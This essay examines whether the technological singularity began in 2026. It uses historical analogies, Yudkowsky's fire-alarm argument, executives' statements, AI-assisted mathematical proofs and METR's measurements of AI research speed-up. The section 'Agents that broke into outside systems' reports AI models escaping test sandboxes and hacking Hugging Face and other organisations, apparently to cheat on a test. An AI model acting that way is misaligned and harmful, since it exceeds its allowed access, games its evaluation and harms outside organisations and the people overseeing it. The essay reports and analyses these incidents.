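People have lived through a great acceleration before, so we can look at whether they recognised it. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration". He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes him as an overlooked forerunner of later believers in the singularity. Adams extended his law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

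Adams got his dates by taking square roots. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he supposed that a "mechanical" phase of thought had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The next phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and the one after that √17, or about 4 years, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase continued until 2000, the later phases would last 20 and 4.5 years and end around 2025. However, the rule gives different answers in different units. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the next phase would last five years instead of 17. Adams's forecast was worthless, but he had correctly recognised an acceleration while living through it.

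Early observers of the Industrial Revolution could doubt the acceleration much more easily than later ones. Historians often date its start in Britain to about 1760, but they estimate that British output per person grew by less than 1 per cent a year until about 1830. In 1848 the economist John Stuart Mill still expected growth to end in a stationary state, and he questioned whether machines had yet lightened anyone's daily work. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884. By then, railways, steamships and telegraphs had made the acceleration very hard to deny. People could therefore recognise the acceleration while living through it, but general recognition came perhaps a century after it began.

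In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity has already happened. He says that we call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He finds all the features that people expect of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, and human life changed in profound and disorienting ways. Markets and bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems that processed information and controlled people.

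The perceptual definition excludes the nineteenth century because it requires progress in AI to accelerate. If it referred to technology in general, the later part of the century would qualify. Thorstad starts from a general formula similar to Eden's, in which the accelerating growth of some quantity leads to a discontinuity in human history. If that quantity is economic output, the nineteenth century qualifies, since by Hanson's figures the doubling time became sixty times shorter. The invention of farming also qualifies, with a doubling time nearly 280 times shorter, but the perceptual definition would exclude it because nobody alive at the time could have seen the change.

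A definition of the singularity that includes the Industrial Revolution is reasonably modest, as long as people don't draw conclusions from it that only follow from stricter definitions. Calling a period a singularity would then put it in the same class as the Industrial Revolution, which is already a large claim, but would not imply that people were about to lose control of their future. Researchers would also have a past example to study, which they lack if the definition requires a superhuman machine. The definition will still seem too broad to anyone who, like Vinge, wants the word for something comparable to the rise of human beings. Its drawback is that most people who hear that the singularity has begun will take it to mean much more.

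### The missing fire alarm

Late recognition can still help if events move slowly. Britain passed its first effective law against child labour in textile mills in 1833, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills opened, and the law still protected many children. Yudkowsky expects late recognition to help less with AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If the three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Each student tried to look calm while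 checking how the others were reacting, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

A fire alarm ends this deadlock by creating common knowledge that there may be a fire, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. It does this even though Yudkowsky considers it weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky argues that no event before AGI will do the same for AI, so people will keep disagreeing about whether it is time to act, and those who wait for agreement will do nothing until "it's too late to help much, in the best case". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprints this passage.

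He adds that even the people building a technology may not know how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as a fire alarm if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was close, but they never widely agreed on any of them, and most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent when machines passed them. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and a year later experts were still arguing about whether anything exceptional had begun.

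Yudkowsky's claim has at least one partial exception. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement by prominent researchers warning that AI could cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini report that within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the alarm bells "deafening" and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. A public declaration can thus work a little like a fire alarm. However, Guterres presented the warning as the shared view of experts who in fact disagreed deeply, so it did not create the agreement Yudkowsky thought was missing.

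### Acting on a number or on agreement

The fire-alarm argument suggests a practical objection to the perceptual definition, which is that people who wait for acceleration to become undeniable may act too late. Suppose acceleration becomes undeniable at time U, precautions take a further period L to put in place, and the danger arrives at time H. People who start preparing at U will be ready only if U + L comes before H, and U will be very late if it is the point at which no reasonable doubt remains. If a new law takes two years and AI time horizons double every four months, horizons will double six times before the law takes effect. Systems that could finish one day's work when politicians proposed the law could finish 64 days' work when it took effect.

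This inference fails if the danger comes long after the acceleration is obvious, as it might if progress were fast but stayed far below superhuman ability. A more general reason not to wait is that people don't need certainty to take precautions. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $20, it is worth taking whenever the loss has more than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Yudkowsky can't remember leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a real fire, but leaving was still sensible because it took so little effort. Undeniable acceleration is therefore too strict a standard for most precautions, even if it is a good standard for using the word "singularity".

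Defenders of shared recognition can reply that some precautions require it. A company can tighten its own security whatever anyone else believes. But it will be reluctant to stop training new models while its rivals continue, and governments seldom keep to a treaty they expect others to break. For such measures, a later warning that everybody accepts may be more useful than an early one that only a few people accept.

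People can act sooner on a measurement than on a consensus, because a number can cross a threshold before most people notice anything. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one is one example. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would give early warning of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that canaries help only if they come well before AGI. People can also dispute what a measurement means when a lot depends on it. Even agreeing on a test may not settle the matter. Two South African experts interviewed by van Rooyen (2026) in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* agreed on the test but reached different verdicts.

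One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested trying to make a fire alarm that would work for AI. A measured threshold could become one if people agreed in advance on the number, who would measure it and what would happen once it was crossed. They would then have to agree only that the number had been reached, not on whether a singularity had begun. Such an agreement would still be difficult, but it should be easier to reach before anyone knows which companies or countries it will restrain first.

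The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is a request for preparation before people agree that the time to act has come. Such a request can persuade people who doubt that the singularity has begun, because they need only accept that it might begin before they are ready. It can also make joint action easier, because signers learn who else is willing to say the same thing publicly. But it is easier to agree on preparing a plan than on using it, and somebody would still have to decide when to use it.

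## Testing the claim that the singularity began in 2026

Between January and November 2026, several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun or was close, but few of them defined the term.

### What the executives said

In January, Musk declared that "we have entered the singularity", according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026). On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis described the current progress of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, and soon afterwards added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios.

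Altman made his statement of 25 July while answering a question about what drives the heads of technology companies. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* gives a fuller version. Altman said that ten years earlier this had been a "far off dream at best", which he and his colleagues discussed at lunch "in a very not serious way". He also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, so he seems to mean a period without a definite start.

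In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Unlike the Collisons, Clark defined the term. He said the singularity is the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to keep up with, and he attributed this definition to Vinge. It is closer to Kurzweil's marker than to superhuman intelligence, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity.

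A social media post reproduced in Investment Watch Blog's *What is the singularity?* (2026) quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as saying in late November that the gains from recursive self-improvement were "so shocking, I can't keep up with it". It also quotes him as saying, "It's occurring now, this month." The quoted remarks do not include the word "singularity", and a second-hand post is weak evidence of his exact words.

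Most of these people stood to gain if others believed them. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic did so in November, and Stripe earns fees from the new companies whose growth it cited as a sign of the singularity. But not everyone with a commercial interest in AI makes this claim. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, but later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as "made up", according to The Week. The executives' interests are a good reason to look for evidence from other people, but they don't show that the claims are false.

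### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped from their sandbox, a sealed testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days. On 30 July, according to Live Science, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also escaped during a test and hacked several organisations.

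James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman that the singularity had begun. He cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". The order of events gives that claim some support. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI took several more days to discover that its agent was responsible, according to van Rooyen.

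Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed incompetence, saying OpenAI had failed to seal the test environment, a routine task for engineers. He described the attack as tedious "script kiddie automation", meaning the work of an amateur with ready-made tools. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group accepted that losing control of an AI would be part of the singularity. But he said the singularity would also involve an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI was able to shut the models down once it knew what they were doing.

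Barrat and Crowcroft could both be right, since a capable agent can escape from a badly built sandbox. But neither addresses whether AI is improving faster. To show that it is, OpenAI would have to run the same test, with the same flaws in the sandbox, on a series of older models and see how quickly their ability to escape had grown.

The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they seem to have comes from people. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the breach was a machine waking up, but it doesn't count against Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine could design a better machine without wanting to.

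### The mathematical results

Supporters have much better evidence in mathematics, where anyone can check a result without trusting the company that produced it. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) bases its case mainly on six days in late November, but the results began in the summer. The table lists the main results and how far mathematicians had checked them by early December.

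| Result | Month | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, with Anthropic's Fable 5 | July | Mathematicians have checked it |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, by OpenAI | September | Many find it credible, but it has no formal recognition |
| 722 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model | October | Mathematicians may need years to work through them all |
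| Proof that large matrices can be multiplied at a lower cost than previously known, by OpenAI | October | Independent mathematicians have written up and extended the proof |
| Riemann Hypothesis, by an Anthropic mathematician with Claude | November | Several computer programs have verified it |
| Rival proofs that VP differs from VNP, by Anthropic and OpenAI | November | Claimed proofs |
| Six papers by Google's Cogentic agents | November | No outside expert had checked any by 28 November |

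VP and VNP are classes of algebraic problems. The conjecture that they differ is related to the question of whether P equals NP. It means, roughly, that some formulas that are easy to describe are very hard to calculate.

The Riemann Hypothesis is the most important result in the table. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function (a point where the function equals zero) has a real part of 1/2, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even integers. The zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

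A computer-checked proof can still mislead people if it proves a slightly different statement or relies on a hidden assumption. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, explains how volunteers ruled out these errors. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His check also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives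 of the zeta function, but not broader versions.

The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, though it doesn't yet qualify for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". It also reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Reading the proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

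Alpöge pointed the project to a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is strong evidence that AI can outdo a professional mathematician at part of the hardest work in the field, though it isn't evidence that AI can do all of that work alone.

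The results may not show that AI progress is accelerating. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had improved an old bound on how many zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts. Bauschard thinks the "real headline" is that a full proof followed only three months later. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company said in August that it did not expect the methods behind the bound to lead to a proof. The short gap may therefore reflect one new idea more than a general increase in the speed of progress.

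Publication dates are also a poor guide to the pace of discovery. Alpöge found his proof on 15 November but seems to have held it back until Anthropic's shares started trading. The two companies posted their VP and VNP proofs five hours apart, which suggests that one was responding to the other. The number of results also depends on spending. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a larger budget can produce more theorems even if the models stay the same. A better test of acceleration would fix a list of open problems in advance and count how many of them AI systems solve each quarter on the same budget.

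Bauschard argues that some of the new knowledge also helps to build better AI, which would be recursive self-improvement. His best example is matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n raised to some power, and OpenAI's proof lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. For n = 10,000, this cuts the number of operations by a factor of 10,000^0.12, or about three. That figure leaves out the fixed overheads of such methods, which have usually been too large for use on real computers. So although the theorem is impressive, it probably hasn't made any AI faster.

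Even with these doubts, the results from July to November fit the third condition of the perceptual definition better than the release dates of new models do. That condition is that acceleration is visible in many new systems and results.

### The sceptics' definitions

When asked whether the singularity had arrived, the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied, "No, and nor does Altman." He pointed out that Altman had forecast only that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Altman contradicts himself only if the singularity requires AI to do that much research. If the singularity is a period, it can start before its main events, as historians date the Industrial Revolution from a time when few people worked in factories.

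Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions himself:

- If the singularity means that technology grows beyond human control, it hasn't happened, because people can still turn AI off and mostly choose not to out of greed.
- If it means that people merge with machines, as Kurzweil expected, that clearly hasn't happened either.
- If it means that nobody can see into the future any more, Marcus thinks we are not there yet.
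- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, he finds the claim "laughable".

For the last of these, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. By his count, AI could do at most two. He wrote this in the summer, and the November results might raise the count a little. Marcus is probably right about all four definitions, but none of them is the perceptual one, so a person could accept everything he says and still think that a period of undeniable acceleration had begun. Marcus himself called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description.

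Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, attribute to Vinge a definition of the singularity that requires a machine to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence. They argue that today's AI does neither. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from doing so.

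This is true, but recursive self-improvement doesn't require a model to change itself. One version of Claude can help train the next, even though neither changes after its own training. A better argument is that people still start and direct every round of training. METR similarly found that AI at Anthropic mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thought that AI still couldn't learn continually, and compared it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

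Riemer and Peter's second argument is that "surpass" makes no sense here, because humans and machines do not share a single scale of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection to talk of superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later versions will at some point exceed human intelligence in the same sense.

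Some invented scores out of ten help to separate what is right in each view.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Household repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| A person | 5 | 6 | 9 |

GPT-6 scores higher than GPT-3 at every skill, so it comes out ahead however much weight each skill gets. GPT-6 and the person both total 20, so a small change in the weights would put one or the other ahead. Riemer and Peter are therefore right that nobody can settle the comparison between GPT-6 and the person without first deciding which skills matter most. But a later model that scored 10 at all three skills would surpass the person, and we wouldn't need a single scale of intelligence to say so. Their argument is a good reason to deny that AI has already surpassed us, but it doesn't show that the idea of AI surpassing us is meaningless.

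Crowcroft raised a different objection to the idea of a self-improvement loop, that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers. But he accepted that the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI is "slowly arriving". The important question is therefore how much each tool speeds up the making of the next, since the existence of a loop is not in dispute.

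### Applying each definition

The best measurement of that effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's pace at about twice its former level. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

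The next table applies each definition to the evidence. The reference year for the perceptual definition is 2023, because the first speed-up in Epoch's index came in 2024.

| Definition | Condition | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual, laboratory staff | They cannot reasonably deny that AI is improving faster than in 2023 | They use unreleased models and see the internal data | They disagree about the size of the speed-up | Met |
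| Perceptual, outside researchers | The same | Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures | Benchmarks may say little about real work | Met for benchmarks, open for real work |
| Perceptual, public | The same | Frequent news of new models and solved problems | Most people see few measurements, and daily life looks normal | Not established |
| Superhuman AI | An AI greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | Claude outpaced a mathematician on the Riemann Hypothesis | AI still fails at tasks that any child can do | Not met |
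| Infinite growth | A measured quantity grows beyond any limit by a finite date | The pace at Anthropic roughly doubled | One change of slope would look the same | Not met |
| Doubled research speed | AI produces two years of progress in one | METR's central estimate is close to 2 | Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 and cover one company | Borderline at Anthropic, not shown elsewhere |
| Economic growth | World output grows by 30 per cent a year | New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent | World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year | Not met |

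The perceptual verdicts assume that progress at roughly twice the old pace is enough to count as the singularity. Anyone who reserves the term for a tenfold speed-up would answer no in all three rows.

The test for infinite growth could become more informative within months. On a curve that follows the blow-up equation, the proportional growth rate is 1/(e × time remaining), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. If the rate doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, half the remaining time passed in that year, and the curve would reach infinity in October 2027, whatever the value of e. The rate would have to double again by April 2027 and once more by July. These dates are only an illustration, because METR compared averages over longer periods. But if Anthropic's pace stayed the same through spring 2027, that would be good evidence against this curve.

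The economic evidence is more about new companies than output. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies formed through its Atlas service had more than doubled, and that its typical new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the typical new customer in 2025 had at the same stage. An analysis of Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, but larger firms were forming at about the same rate. If one-person firms produced 5 per cent of a country's output, 20 per cent more of them would give a one-time increase in output of about 1 per cent. Marcus cites contrary evidence that some employers who had cut staff in the hope that AI would replace them were hiring again.

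### Disagreements about the word and about the facts

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposed testing whether people disagree only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing what they still disagree about. Most of the July disagreement disappears under this test. Without the word "singularity", Altman was saying that AI had come much further in ten years than he and his colleagues had seriously expected, and Russell was saying that AI did not yet do most AI research. Both statements can be true. Yampolskiy objected that rapid progress is not itself the singularity, but he did not deny that progress was rapid.

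The two South African experts interviewed by van Rooyen agreed that the test was whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but they still disagreed about the facts. Steven Boykey Sidley, an investor, said that this had started, because Claude would design and write the next Claude with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, disagreed. METR's finding that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers supports Rosman.

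Four other factual questions remain: how much faster progress has become, whether the rate is still rising, how much of the increase AI caused, and whether better benchmark scores bring similar gains in ordinary work. People could settle these without agreeing on what "the singularity" means.

Informed people still expressed doubts after METR's report, but few denied that AI was improving faster. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but doubt that it will lead to an intelligence explosion, because each further gain takes more resources and ideas are probably getting harder to find. Naam mainly questions whether benchmarks measure real work. Both positions are compatible with the evidence that scores are rising faster than in 2023. That speed-up appears in public data on several measures, so denying it has become unreasonable.

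The second speed-up, which METR dates from late 2025, is easier to doubt. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue there had been only one change, a jump at Claude Mythos. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If specialists could hold that view in good faith, the second speed-up was not yet undeniable to outsiders when Altman spoke in July. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates for very powerful AI earlier after the report. thezvi thinks anyone who had listened to the companies should have changed their mind months before, but outsiders had good reason to be wary of claims from companies that were about to sell shares.

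The evidence for the second speed-up is also much harder to check than the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people with no connection to Anthropic recompiled Alpöge's code within a day, and anyone with enough computing power can do it again. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating METR's analysis, and METR says that even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders can reasonably withhold judgement on how large the second speed-up is and how much of it AI caused. Everyone, including Anthropic's staff, can reasonably doubt that the rate is still rising.
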